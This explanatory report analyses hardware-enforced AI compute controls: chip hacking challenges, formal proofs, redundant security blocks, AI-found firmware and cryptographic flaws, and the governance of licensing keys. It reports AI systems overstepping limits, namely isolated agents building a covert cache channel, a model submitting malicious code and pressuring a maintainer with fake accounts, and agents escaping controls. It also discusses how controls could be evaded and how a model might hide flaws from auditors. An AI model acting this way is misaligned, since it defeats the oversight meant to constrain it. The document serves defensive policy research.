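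Raspberry Pi released a revised chip in July 2025. According to the company's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge*, the revision fixed every security flaw from the challenge except the one in the permanent memory, for which the company promised advice on storing secrets more safely. By then the company had sold more than half a million boards, many with the original chip. Owners of those older boards could protect against some of the flaws by changing settings, but they had no remedy for the others.

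The revised chip lasted 14 months. Ledger Donjon's *Photon-Emission-Guided Laser Fault Injection Enables RP2350 Secure Debug* (2026) reported that a security team recovered a secret from it, using physical access, destructive preparation and about $250,000 of laboratory equipment. August (2026), in *Laser Your Way Into Debug Mode On The RP2350*, was impressed that such a simple chip took so much effort to attack. But $250,000 is the value of one team's equipment, and another team may find a cheaper way.

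The company's second challenge offered $20,000 for a practical side-channel attack on the software that decrypts the chip's firmware. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2* reported no winner after almost six months, so the company switched off some of the defenses and extended the deadline to October 31, 2026. A lack of winners would be only mild evidence of strength, because Muench spent several months on the first challenge and $20,000 is not much for that amount of specialist work.

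The RP2350 contains proprietary parts, so the challenge tested the value of inviting attacks more than the value of a fully open design. It also provides little evidence about what a hostile AI system could do without human help, because none of the attacks used software alone.

### Does secrecy help?

Secrecy has probably delayed attackers, so the evidence does not all support openness. Nobody has publicly broken the most highly certified anti-tamper modules, whose makers reveal little, and the Xbox One's defenses held for over 12 years partly because researchers could not see inside it. The more open RP2350 held for less than five months. This comparison is biased toward the secretive products, since successful attackers may have kept quiet.

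Keeping the design secret is more useful for a tamper-responsive casing than for a cipher. An attacker can make any number of mistakes while testing ideas against a cipher, but a mistake with the casing may destroy the device, so attackers who don't know where the sensors are risk ruining hardware to find them. The loss matters less to someone with a large fleet. If an owner had to ruin 100 accelerators, worth $3.4 million in total, to learn the layout of a casing, the cost spread over 100,000 accelerators would be $34 each.

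A manufacturer can keep some of this advantage by making the secret different for every device, as with casings that generate their own key. The secret then works like a key in Kerckhoffs's sense, and the manufacturer can publish the rest of the design, because learning one casing's secret doesn't reveal another's.

Publishing flaws also has a downside. Eben Upton, Raspberry Pi's chief executive, acknowledged under the company's announcement that the best policy may change as more vulnerable devices come into use. But he thinks reassuring customers about flaws that attackers already know doesn't work. This suggests inviting attacks on early samples of AI chips before mass production, since the chips may be impossible to repair after sale.

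Hiding the casing's layout adds almost no protection against an AI system that has no human help, because the system cannot touch the casing. Hiding the firmware may slow such a system down, but it also slows the outside researchers who might find a flaw before the system does.

### What a formal proof covers

Inviting attacks can reveal flaws but cannot show that none remain. Formal verification aims to show that a design has no flaws of a precisely stated class. Engineers write a specification, an exact statement of what a program or circuit must do, and a mathematical model of how it works. They then prove that the model meets the specification for every possible input, and a computer checks the proof.

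A simplified license counter shows how this works. Let *a* be the remaining allowance, and let the specification be that the circuit is off whenever *a* = 0. The proof has three parts:

1. When the power comes on, *a* = 0 and the circuit is off, so the specification holds.
2. A valid license makes *a* greater than zero. The specification restricts the circuit only at zero, so it still holds.
3. Each operation lowers *a* by one. If this brings *a* to zero, the circuit switches off in the same step, so the specification holds again.

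The specification is true at the start and stays true after every permitted step, so it is true after any number of steps in any order. An AI system could know every detail of this circuit and still find no sequence of licenses and operations that kept it running with the counter at zero. But the model contains only these steps, so the proof does not cover a disturbance in the supply voltage that changes the counter. It also does not cover theft of the signing key.

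The best-known software example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel whose developers proved that its code matches its specification. The proof assumes that the processor works correctly. Dalrymple (2025), in *flexHEG*, also cites HACMS, a program that the US military research agency DARPA ran from 2013 to 2017, as evidence that software can be completely free of exploitable bugs. Dalrymple argues that in software "the defender just wins" if both sides do as well as possible.

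A proof does not guarantee security against every kind of attack, because the specification may omit something important. The claim that engineers have ruled out particular flaws is more convincing. Much of the work also remains undone. Dalrymple mentions that someone would still have to add Nvidia's drivers to seL4 and verify them.

Dalrymple, a co-author of the flexHEG proposal, is less certain about physical attacks but still hopeful. Any device has a boundary, so designers should in principle be able to list every way information could cross it, then block each one or mask it with noise. But it is hard to know when the list is complete, as became clear when a new technique defeated the Actel chip.

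Nvidia already uses proofs in the kind of firmware that would contain a license check. AdaCore's *Adoption of SPARK Ushers in a New Era in Security-Critical Software Development* describes how Nvidia began using SPARK, a programming language with built-in proof tools. In a three-month trial in late 2018, a small team converted nearly all the code of two security programs from C to SPARK. Nvidia then adopted SPARK for selected firmware, including permanent start-up code and the software that checks whether an accelerator's firmware is authentic.

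The more basic of these proofs show that a program will never make certain errors while running, such as writing outside its assigned memory. James Xu, an Nvidia security manager, estimated that this eliminates about 70 percent of common vulnerabilities. The remaining 30 percent include mistakes in logic, where a program runs without crashing but does the wrong thing. Ruling those out requires a stronger proof, which shows that the program matches its specification. Nvidia has done this only for some critical components.

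*Proving Safety at Scale*, Bristol's AdaCore summary of a talk by Nvidia engineers, is likely to be favorable because AdaCore sells the tools, but it acknowledges that the proofs cover only selected modules. Where proven code relies on unproven code, engineers have to test what the unproven code returns. Each Nvidia chip contains 10 to 40 small control processors, so a proven license check would have a lot of less certain code around it.

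A proof that the driver check was correct would not have protected the RTX 3060's mining limiter. Nvidia itself had approved the driver that disabled the limiter, so even a perfect check would have accepted it.

### Provably compliant hardware

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose using proofs to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people in most intellectual work. Their "provably compliant hardware" would run a program only if it came with a valid proof that it obeyed the rules. The AI system could write the proof itself. Finding a proof may take exceptional ability, but checking one is a mechanical routine that can run on "inexpensive, extremely reliable hardware". Because no system can prove a false statement, however intelligent it is, a simple chip could constrain a system far more capable than the chip's designers.

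If proof-based controls worked, they would fully answer the worry about a system that studies its own hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro call this approach the only path that guarantees safe, controlled AGI. They expect proofs to help prevent threats such as biological weapons and mass manipulation, because they believe physical and social systems can be modeled precisely.

Critics object that a proof is about a mathematical description, and someone still has to show that the description matches the world. For example, before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used an automated tool to check part of its landing system's digital design in every permitted state. The check ruled out a class of design errors, but it didn't prove that the landing would succeed or that no transistor would fail on the way.

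For AI, there are two gaps between the proof and the real world. The first is that nobody can state some rules precisely in terms a chip could check, such as a rule that a program must never help anyone make a biological weapon. Stating that rule would require a reliable model of biology and of how people would use the program's answers. In 2022, an advanced simulation of a living cell covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. This objection seems decisive against Tegmark and Omohundro's broadest claims, at least for now. But it barely affects a rule like "stop when the allowance reaches zero", which refers only to the state of the chip.

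The second gap is between the physical chip and its model, and it affects every rule. A proof about the model cannot make a transistor behave as the model assumes. Advocates of formal methods reply that engineers have neglected proofs because they took too much work, and that AI is making them much easier. Easier proofs would extend verification to more of the chip's code and circuits, but they would not close this gap.

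A proof is more useful when the control is meant to bind an AI system that can act only through software. Such a system mostly has to work within the digital steps described by the proof's model of the hardware, so the proof could rule out most of its options. There are exceptions, such as Plundervolt, which caused physical faults using software alone. Designers would have to prevent the software from changing any setting that can cause such faults, and their proof would have to cover that restriction.

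Sensors can narrow the gap further by stopping the chip when conditions leave the range where the model is valid. The RP2350's detectors were designed to do this and caught many disturbances, but they missed enough for attacks to remain feasible.

Each of Petrie's blocks has only about one two-millionth of an H100's transistors, which makes it well suited to verification. Chip designers already prove small circuits correct and test larger ones in simulation, so proving that one block counts properly should be manageable. Proving that no useful computation on the chip can avoid the blocks would be much harder.

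### Would thousands of copies help?

Petrie's other answer to imperfect hardware is redundancy. Suppose an attack defeats each block with probability *q*, the outcomes are independent, and a single working block is enough to stop the chip. The chance of defeating all *n* blocks is then:

- chance of total failure = *q*ⁿ

Under these assumptions, even very weak blocks together give strong protection. If an attack works on each block 99 percent of the time, the chance that it works on all 1,000 is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004.

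Now suppose there is also a 1 percent chance that every block has the same exploitable flaw. The formula becomes:

- chance of total failure = 0.01 + 0.99 × *q*ⁿ

| Number of blocks | Independent failures only | With a 1 percent chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | About 1% |
| 10,000 | Practically zero | 1% |

If all the blocks share a flaw, 10,000 are hardly better than 1,000, so adding a second design is more useful than adding copies. Suppose a manufacturer starts with 1,000 blocks of a design that has a 1 percent chance of a flaw. Adding 1,000 more of the same kind would leave the risk at 1 percent. If it instead added 1,000 blocks of a second design with its own, independent 1 percent chance of a flaw, and either design could stop the chip, the risk would fall to about 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01 percent.

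Variety matters even more against an adversary that is good at analysis. Defeating blocks one at a time takes physical work, which an AI system can't do by itself, and a thousand copies multiply that work, but a flaw that all the copies share has to be found only once. The 1 percent should represent the chance that an exploitable flaw exists at all, because a capable enough system might find any flaw that exists.

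These figures also depend on how many blocks an attacker has to defeat. Petrie writes "every single security block" in the introduction but "the majority" in the description of the design. If a majority is enough, the same weak blocks give almost no protection, since an attack that works 99 percent of the time would defeat about 990 of 1,000. Redundancy then helps only if the attack fails on most blocks. At a 40 percent success rate, the chance of defeating at least half of them is below one in a billion. Designers would need to establish how many working blocks it takes to stop the chip before relying on the number of blocks.

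Petrie proposes varying the blocks in several ways. Different physical layouts of the same circuit would protect against a weakness in one layout, but not against a mistake in the underlying logic. Different signature algorithms would protect against a mathematical breakthrough. Some blocks could instead share a secret 256-bit key with the regulator, which avoids public-key cryptography but puts a secret back on the chip. If all 10,000 blocks on each of a million chips worked this way, the regulator would have to guard 320 gigabytes of keys.

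Different designs can still fail together if they come from the same factory, rely on the same design software, or depend on one office that holds all the signing keys. For flexHEG, Petrie and Aarne suggest buying guarantee processors from three manufacturers, running the same instructions on each, and acting on the majority result. If each processor had an independent 1 percent chance of being compromised, the chance of two or more being compromised would be about 0.03 percent. But all three would run the same program, so an error in it would affect them all.

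Using several different designs also makes accidental shutdowns more likely if any one of them can stop the chip. If five designs each have a 1 percent chance of a fault that blocks legitimate work, the chance of at least one such fault is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5 percent.

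## What can AI systems do against firmware, chips and cryptography?

In 2026, AI systems found a serious flaw in the code that starts most servers and mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both findings matter for hardware-enforced controls, because a license check needs sound firmware and signatures that nobody can forge. There is much less evidence about what AI can do against circuits. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether a model can get past a hardware control on the machine it runs on.

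These abilities are growing quickly. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) reports a horizon of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. It also estimates that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. CNAS's shortest development time for a hardened AI chip is 18 months, or five doublings:

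- 27 hours × 2⁵ = 864 hours, or about five months of full-time work

If the trend continued, the first of these chips would face models with a time horizon about 32 times as long as that of the models available when its designers started. METR's tasks mostly involve software, so the trend provides little direct evidence about attacks on hardware. But it is a reason not to judge a control only against the models that exist when engineers design it.

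### Flaws in start-up code

In early 2025, AI mainly helped experts work faster. Microsoft used its Security Copilot tool to look for flaws in open-source bootloaders, the programs that load an operating system once the firmware is running. It estimated that the tool saved about a week of work. SC Media's *Microsoft touts bug finds from Security Copilot* reported a total of 20 flaws, which could let attackers bypass secure boot. The bootloaders' developers fixed them that February.

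By 2026, AI models were doing more of the work themselves. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) describes a flaw in EDK II, open-source code that most hardware makers use in the firmware that starts a computer. Google's models found it in May, and an unreleased Anthropic model found it separately in early September. The Anthropic model worked from the code alone, without crash reports or testing tools. EDK II's maintainers rated the flaw's severity 9.5 out of 10. In a laboratory, Google's team used the flaw to start an unsigned operating system on a machine with secure boot enabled.

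An attacker would need to reach the machine over a network during the short time it takes to start up that way. The attacker could then crash the machine, but would also need to know its exact firmware version to run code on it. This flaw would not by itself unlock a licensed chip, because EDK II starts a server's main processor, while a license check would be in the accelerator's own firmware.

The flaw's age is more worrying. *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware* (Faisal, 2026) relays Anthropic's account that maintainers had revised the code four times, security auditors had reviewed it, and automated testing projects had targeted it. The affected part of EDK II had also lacked a designated maintainer since mid-2023. This protection held for 18 years partly because nobody had noticed the mistake. Capable AI models make it much riskier for a control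 to depend on its flaws going unnoticed.

The two companies' models found the same flaw within about four months of each other, using different tools. Fixing flaws helps much more if capable searchers tend to find the same ones, because attackers would then probably have found the ones that defenders fix. One case cannot show whether they do, especially since EDK II is an obvious place to look.

AI may also help find logic mistakes, which Nvidia's basic proofs do not rule out and conventional automated tools rarely detect. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using language models to find them, and the simplest worked best. This helps defenders with small budgets, but it also means attackers may not need elaborate tools.

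### Reconstructing programs and chips

Manufacturers often distribute firmware only as machine code, which is hard for people to read. AI has made this much less of an obstacle. 404 Media's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (2026) describes hobbyists using AI to rebuild the source code of commercial video games from the finished programs, a job that used to take teams of volunteers years. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) explains that the work suits AI agents because a computer can check the rebuilt program against the original.

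Firmware is also a finished program, so the same kind of check should be possible for anyone who has a readable copy. Encryption can keep them from getting one only until someone breaks it, and researchers have already decrypted AMD's microcode updates. A manufacturer should therefore assume that a capable AI system with a readable copy of the firmware can understand it.

No comparable demonstration for a complete modern chip seems to be public. Reconstructing a chip's circuits starts with taking the chip apart and photographing its layers, which an AI system cannot do without people and a laboratory. The analysis that follows is also an enormous job. At the 30 cents per logic gate that Anderson reported for smartcards, and with four transistors per gate, reconstructing an H100 would cost:

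- 80 billion transistors ÷ 4 × $0.30 = $6 billion

This is only a rough indication, because an accelerator repeats many of its circuits but has far smaller features than a smartcard. AI could greatly reduce the labor of analyzing the images, but an attacker would still need to produce them.

AI can already design new circuits. Downing (2026), in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*, covers Frostbite, a processor that a startup's AI agents designed. In tests before manufacture, it delivered 4.59 times the performance per watt of a simple conventional core, or 3.83 times on the 15 workloads that AI had not tuned. Designing a processor and working out how someone else's works are different tasks, but both require an understanding of circuits. The result also makes it more likely that AI systems will help design the chips meant to control them.

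### Weaknesses in cryptography

The attacks on TPMs left the mathematics of their signatures intact, but in 2026 AI systems began to find weaknesses in the mathematics of cryptography. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported a new attack on a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. It also reported a result that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was considering as a future standard because it was supposed to resist quantum computers. Neither result affected any product in use.

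According to CyberScoop, the attack halves HAWK's effective key strength, so keys would have to be twice as long to give the same protection. The Hacker News (2026) gave Anthropic's estimates of the work needed to break each version:

| Version | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ | About 67 million times |
| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ | About 4 trillion times |
| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² | About 8 × 10³¹ times |

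The two larger versions remain impractical to attack despite these reductions. Anthropic's model developed and checked the result in about 60 hours, with some involvement from a human researcher. Researchers had been able to try to break HAWK since 2022, and it had passed two rounds of expert review. Qtonic Quantum, a newsletter, reported that HAWK was withdrawn 17 hours after the public announcement, although its designers had received the attack in June and had weeks to check it.

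Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* on December 2 that AI companies had told the US government about discoveries affecting some cryptography already in use. The government saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but urged the operators of its most sensitive networks to switch to quantum-resistant cryptography faster. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The companies did not name the affected schemes or publish their methods, but said that NIST's post-quantum standards were unaffected.

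An outsider therefore can't tell whether the weaknesses affect the signature schemes a license check might use. Until the companies or the government name the affected schemes, the designer of a new chip would be unwise to rely on a conventional signature scheme alone.

Anthropic's other recent results, published on November 30, concern the mathematics behind the post-quantum standards. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and some lattice problems seem too hard even for quantum computers. ML-DSA, one of NIST's signature standards, uses lattices with extra structure for efficiency. Anthropic's model found a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure.

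CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, describes how the algorithm's running time grows. Let *n* be the size of each structured part of the lattice. With a fixed number of parts, the time grows roughly like *n* raised to a multiple of log *n*, which is much slower than exponential growth. A simplified comparison, which ignores all constants, shows the difference:

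| *n* | Exponential growth, 2ⁿ | The new kind of growth, *n* to the power log₂ *n* |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2²⁵⁶ | 256⁸ = 2⁶⁴ |
| 512 | 2⁵¹² | 512⁹ = 2⁸¹ |

With the constants included, CIRG estimates that an attack on even the smallest version of ML-DSA would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, which is much worse than the best known attacks. ML-DSA also keeps *n* at 256 and reaches higher security levels by adding more parts, so the slower growth in *n* doesn't translate directly into an attack on it.

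CIRG concludes that the attack falls far short of breaking the standards, but expects researchers to improve it soon. NIST (2026) also remains confident in its standards. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advises organizations that use the standards to do nothing for now except prepare to change their key size or algorithm later. That advice is easy to follow in software but much harder in a chip.

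### A signature scheme fixed in silicon

If someone learned to forge a regulator's signatures, they could license every chip that relied on the same scheme, with almost no effort per chip. Guarding the signing key would not prevent this, because the forger would not need the key.

Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027. A chip whose signature scheme is fixed in its wiring can't switch to a new one. If a manufacturer settles on a design in 2028, sells the chip until 2031, and each chip lasts five years, the last chips will still depend on that scheme in 2036. The scheme would have to stay secure for eight years after the design was settled, whereas HAWK looked sound to expert reviewers for about four years.

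License checks have one advantage over encrypted messages. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, quotes a warning from the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. Nobody gains by collecting licenses this way, since an old license is useless. A forged license is useful only while the chip is in service, so the signature scheme only has to stay secure for that long.

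The NSA's advice surprised Schneier because the post-quantum algorithms are all relatively new, and what happened to HAWK supports his caution. But CIRG points out that delaying the switch to them would prolong reliance on older systems, which a quantum computer could break with far less effort than the new lattice attack requires. It recommends that designers use hybrids of schemes with different mathematical foundations, choose the highest security level that each use can support, and build systems whose schemes can be replaced quickly.

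A hybrid suits a license check well. The chip would accept a license only if it carried valid signatures from two schemes, so a forger would have to break both. One scheme could be SLH-DSA, a NIST standard based on hash functions, which would be unaffected by any advance in attacks on lattice-based schemes. Petrie's idea of using different algorithms in different blocks offers similar protection, provided the blocks that use the unbroken algorithm can stop the chip on their own.

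Replacing a scheme quickly is more difficult. A firmware check could receive a new scheme in an update, but whoever signs the firmware could also use an update to weaken the check. Petrie's embedded blocks avoid this risk because nobody can change them, but that means their designers would have to build in any alternative scheme before knowing which one would fail.

Post-quantum signatures also take up more space. An ML-DSA signature is at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 bytes for a common elliptic-curve signature. If each of 10,000 blocks needed its own signature, a round of licenses for one chip would grow from 640 kilobytes to about 24 megabytes. The checking circuits would probably be larger too. If each block needed ten times Petrie's 40,000 transistors, all 10,000 would use 5 percent of an H100's transistors instead of 0.5 percent. That share would no longer be negligible, though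 a manufacturer might accept it.

### Circuits that used physics nobody had modeled

Two older experiments often come up in discussions of whether a computer could exploit its own hardware. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996), Adrian Thompson used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit that could distinguish a slow electrical signal from one ten times faster. The algorithm tested random configurations on an FPGA, a reconfigurable chip, then repeatedly altered and recombined the best ones and tested the results. After several thousand rounds, it produced a circuit that worked without a clock and used fewer than 40 of the 100 available cells.

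According to the circuit diagram, some of those cells had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson disabled them. The circuit evidently relied on physical effects that the diagram left out. It also performed worse on a different part of the same chip and worked properly only within a limited temperature range.

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (2002) describes a similar surprise. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell wanted an evolutionary algorithm to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. Some of the best-scoring circuits worked as radio receivers, picking up signals from nearby computers rather than generating their own.

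Both experiments show that a search can find and use physical effects its designers never considered, if it gets feedback from a real device. They illustrate why a proof about a digital model of a chip cannot cover everything the chip does.

But neither experiment involved an AI system studying its own hardware. The algorithms didn't understand the circuits or run on them. The experimenters let the algorithms rearrange the hardware thousands of times and scored every attempt, and no control restricted them. A model running on an accelerator can't rewire it. Thompson's circuit also depended on the peculiarities of one small area of one chip, so a similar discovery on one accelerator might not work on another.

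### Has anyone tested a model against its own hardware?

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* describes what appears to be the closest published case. Agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another communicated through a physical side effect of the processor they shared. This shows that current models can make practical use of how their machine behaves physically. But the barrier they crossed was software that separates programs, not a rule about what the chip may do, and crossing it gave them no power over a license or a meter.

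Other incidents show that models can act on people and systems outside their own machine. During a UK AI Security Institute test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* mentions an incident in which AI agents escaped their intended controls and together compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A control that is secure against a model acting alone could therefore fail if the model got help or access elsewhere.

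The lack of a published test is not evidence that hardware controls would hold, because companies may have run such tests privately and the strongest proposed controls do not exist yet. Researchers could still learn something by having a model try to bypass a dummy license check on an isolated machine and publishing only whether it succeeded. Success would be clear evidence of a problem, but failure would be harder to interpret because the model might not have tried its best and a later model might do better.

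### What defenders gain

Defenders can use the same abilities and have some advantages over an attacker. A manufacturer can search its source code and full circuit design for flaws before it makes any chips, while an attacker may have to start from a finished product.

In the EDK II case, AI did much of the repair work as well as finding the flaw. Anthropic's model wrote a fix, tests for it, versions for older releases, and rules for detecting attacks. The company's researchers checked this work before sending the fix to the maintainers. Security researchers have had similar success using AI on other widely used software. An OpenAI model helped uncover a flaw in the programming language PHP, a discovery that *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026) called one of AI's most consequential in security so far.

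Delivering the fixes is now the slow part. Google's models found the EDK II flaw in May, the maintainers published their advisory on October 22, and manufacturers were still releasing updated firmware for individual server models in December. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warned that the fix could take months to reach machines in use. Attackers can move faster. PHP's developers released their fixes on October 21, and SC Media UK reported that attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers by October 26, though it had seen no mass attacks.

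CNAS's rule against outdated firmware would make owners install a patch promptly, but it could not make manufacturers test and release one sooner. If a regulator cut off outdated chips before a patch was ready, it would also shut down the chips of owners who had done nothing wrong.

AI could help even more by writing proofs. A program called Lean has verified every step of the proofs in Anthropic's lattice papers. If AI systems can write proofs about new mathematics, they can probably take over much of the work of proving that a license counter or a signature check matches its specification, though people would still have to get the specification right.

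Machine-checked proofs also reduce the risk of relying on an untrustworthy AI auditor. A model could deliberately leave a flaw out of its report to make a control fail, and nobody might notice, but a sound checker would reject a false proof. For flaws that proofs do not cover, a manufacturer could have models from several developers examine the same design. The EDK II flaw shows that this can work, because either company's model would have found it without the other.

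None of this can repair fixed circuits or permanent start-up code in chips already sold, although new firmware may sometimes work around a flaw. Defenders therefore benefit most from AI before production begins, while attackers can keep attacking the finished chip with better models for years. To benefit fully, a manufacturer would have to delay production until the best available models had stopped finding serious flaws, and keep enough of the control in replaceable firmware to deal with the ones they missed.

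## What must be decided and enforced outside the chip?

Even a chip that nobody breaks can only enforce rules about things it can measure. It can count operations, check a signature or confirm that a model's hash matches an approved one. It can't determine whether the approved model is safe, and it has no effect on older chips that lack the control. People and institutions have to handle both problems, and the chip's casing and signature checks can't prevent their mistakes.

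### Rules met on paper

Volkswagen's emissions fraud shows how a product can pass an accurate test and still break the rule it is meant to enforce. The cars' software detected laboratory tests and fully activated the emission controls only during them. On the road, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers uncovered the problem by measuring the exhaust of cars in ordinary traffic.

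A rule for AI chips could fail in a similar way. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest requiring developers to use a certain amount of computing power to supervise each model they deploy. A guarantee processor could measure how much they use, and the rule might discourage rivals from saving money on safety. But a developer could meet the requirement with supervision that never catches anything.

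Enforcing a general rule against dangerous work would require a program that could tell from technical data alone whether a computation was dangerous. Aarne and Petrie doubt this is feasible. A trusted outsider could supply the missing context, such as who wants the result and why, but would gain a great deal of power over users.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* recommends limiting the amount of computation, which it calls a "pragmatic, albeit indirect, proxy for AI risk". It recommends this over testing models for dangerous abilities, because tests can miss dangers that nobody has thought of.

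This proxy becomes less reliable over time because the same amount of computation produces a more capable model each year. Ansari also describes several ways to improve a model without much more training. Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model, typically takes less than 1 percent of the computation used in the original training. Under a limit of 10²⁶ operations, a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ could therefore gain a dangerous skill through fine-tuning while its total stayed below 9.1 × 10²⁵. Developers can also use a large model to train a smaller one that stays below the limit, or let a model compute for longer before it answers.

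*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that experts adjust the limit when new models match older ones with less computation. The chip would enforce whatever limit they chose, even if it was badly out of date.

### Who decides to stop?

In the paper on embedded off-switches, Petrie leaves open how the authorizer should decide whom to license. Someone has to notice a danger, find the evidence convincing and refuse to renew a license, all before the AI system does serious harm.

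A dead-man switch stops a chip unless the authorizer renews its permission, so no one has to act to shut it down. But Petrie's figures of a million chips and two renewals per chip per day imply two million renewals daily. No staff could consider them one by one, so a computer would have to approve routine requests. The chips would then keep running until someone intervened, as with an ordinary off button. One remedy is to make the signing computer depend on fresh human approval every few days.

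The authorizer also needs information from sources the AI system doesn't control. If the authorizer relies on safety reports the system helped write, or logs from a server the system manages, the system could influence the decision without touching the chip. Inspectors and whistleblowers are useful partly because they don't depend on those records.

The length of a license determines how quickly a refusal takes effect. Suppose each license restores a chip to its full allowance, and the owner always renews when half of it is left:

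| | One-day license | Thirty-day license |
|---|---|---|
| Longest a chip can run after the authorizer starts refusing | 24 hours | 30 days |
| Shortest network failure that could stop a chip | 12 hours | 15 days |
| Renewals per chip per year | 730 | About 24 |

A three-day network failure would stop every chip with a one-day license and none with a 30-day license. But 30 days is a long time to wait for a dangerous system to stop. The authorizer could give long licenses to a hospital's chips and short ones to a cluster that trains new models.

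An expired license doesn't have to stop all work. Petrie and colleagues describe a "baseline ruleset" that would always allow some computation, such as work on small clusters or the use of models that authorities have approved as safe. This would make network failures less harmful, so the authorizer could issue shorter licenses. But Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that an approval nobody can revoke would keep a model running even if it were later found to be dangerous. They also warn that corrections to the baseline might not reach every chip, because owners would have little reason to install them.

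### Who keeps the signing keys?

Backup copies of the signing key guard against its loss but make theft easier. Requiring several parties to sign is a better compromise. Suppose five parties each have their own key, and each key has an independent 5 percent chance of theft and a 5 percent chance of being unavailable when needed:

| Signatures required | Chance that a thief can issue licenses | Chance that nobody can issue licenses |
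|---|---|---|
| One, with only one key in existence | 5% | 5% |
| Any one of five | 23% | Practically zero |
| Any three of five | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| All five | Practically zero | 23% |

The three-of-five rule does well on both counts only if the keys are independent. Coercion is the most likely threat to that independence, since a government can pressure every key holder within its borders. Five offices in one country may therefore offer little more protection than one.

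Separate keys for different batches of chips limit the damage from a theft. If a million chips were divided into 100 batches, a stolen key would unlock 10,000 chips, the smallest number that would interest the main adversary Petrie considers. Aarne and Petrie want each customer to receive a random assortment of devices, so that nobody can buy up a compromised batch. A stolen key would then work on only about 1 percent of the chips in a typical large data center. Separate keys don't help if one office stores all 100 together. Because Petrie's embedded design puts the public key in fixed wiring, each new key would require a change to the manufacturing pattern.

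The signing rule also determines how much power governments have over one another. Petrie and colleagues mention licenses that need a signature from any one of several governments, and licenses that need signatures from most or all of them. If one signature is enough, the chips shut down only when every government refuses to sign. This protects owners from a single hostile state, but one careless or deceived signer could keep a dangerous system running. If every government must sign, any one of them can stop all the chips and demand concessions for letting them run.

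Aarne and Petrie describe an even worse case, in which a state finds a way around the control on its own chips and then refuses to sign for everyone else's. As a compromise, they propose that new rules require every major state's approval, but that a majority be able to extend existing rules. A group of states might still publicly agree to stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones for its own data centers. Aarne and Petrie suggest that tamper-resistant signing devices could number each signature to prevent conflicting approvals, but they leave the details to future research.

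### Is the control itself a danger?

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with US export rules. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reports that the regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking, as well as unnamed American experts who said that Nvidia had mature technology for locating chips and disabling them remotely. Nvidia denied having any such backdoor. The US government had cleared the H20 for sale in China only about two weeks earlier, so the suspicion alone could have cost Nvidia business.

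That August, Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argued that such controls should not exist, calling them "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and a single point of failure. It compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. It also cited the US government's Clipper chip as proof that government access weakens a system and destroys users' confidence.

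The comparison with the car is fair, because a license does give an outsider power over the owner's property. "Backdoor" is a less accurate description of Petrie's embedded off-switch, which would be public and would not let the authorizer read data. Someone who stole the signing key could use it to keep chips running but not to stop them. An attacker could shut down other people's chips only by destroying the keys or blocking renewals until the licenses ran out, so backup keys and longer licenses protect against sabotage as well as accidents. The objection that licensing creates a single point of failure applies to a scheme with one key, but much less to one with several independent signers.

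The Clipper chip's best-known flaw helped users hide messages from the FBI, although Nvidia's account of the chip emphasizes flaws that malicious parties could have exploited. The chip is a better precedent for the loss of trust than for that kind of attack. The government planned to split each chip's key between two agencies, but both were American, which gave foreign buyers little reassurance. Shared signing by rival states would address this better, but no institution exists to organize it.

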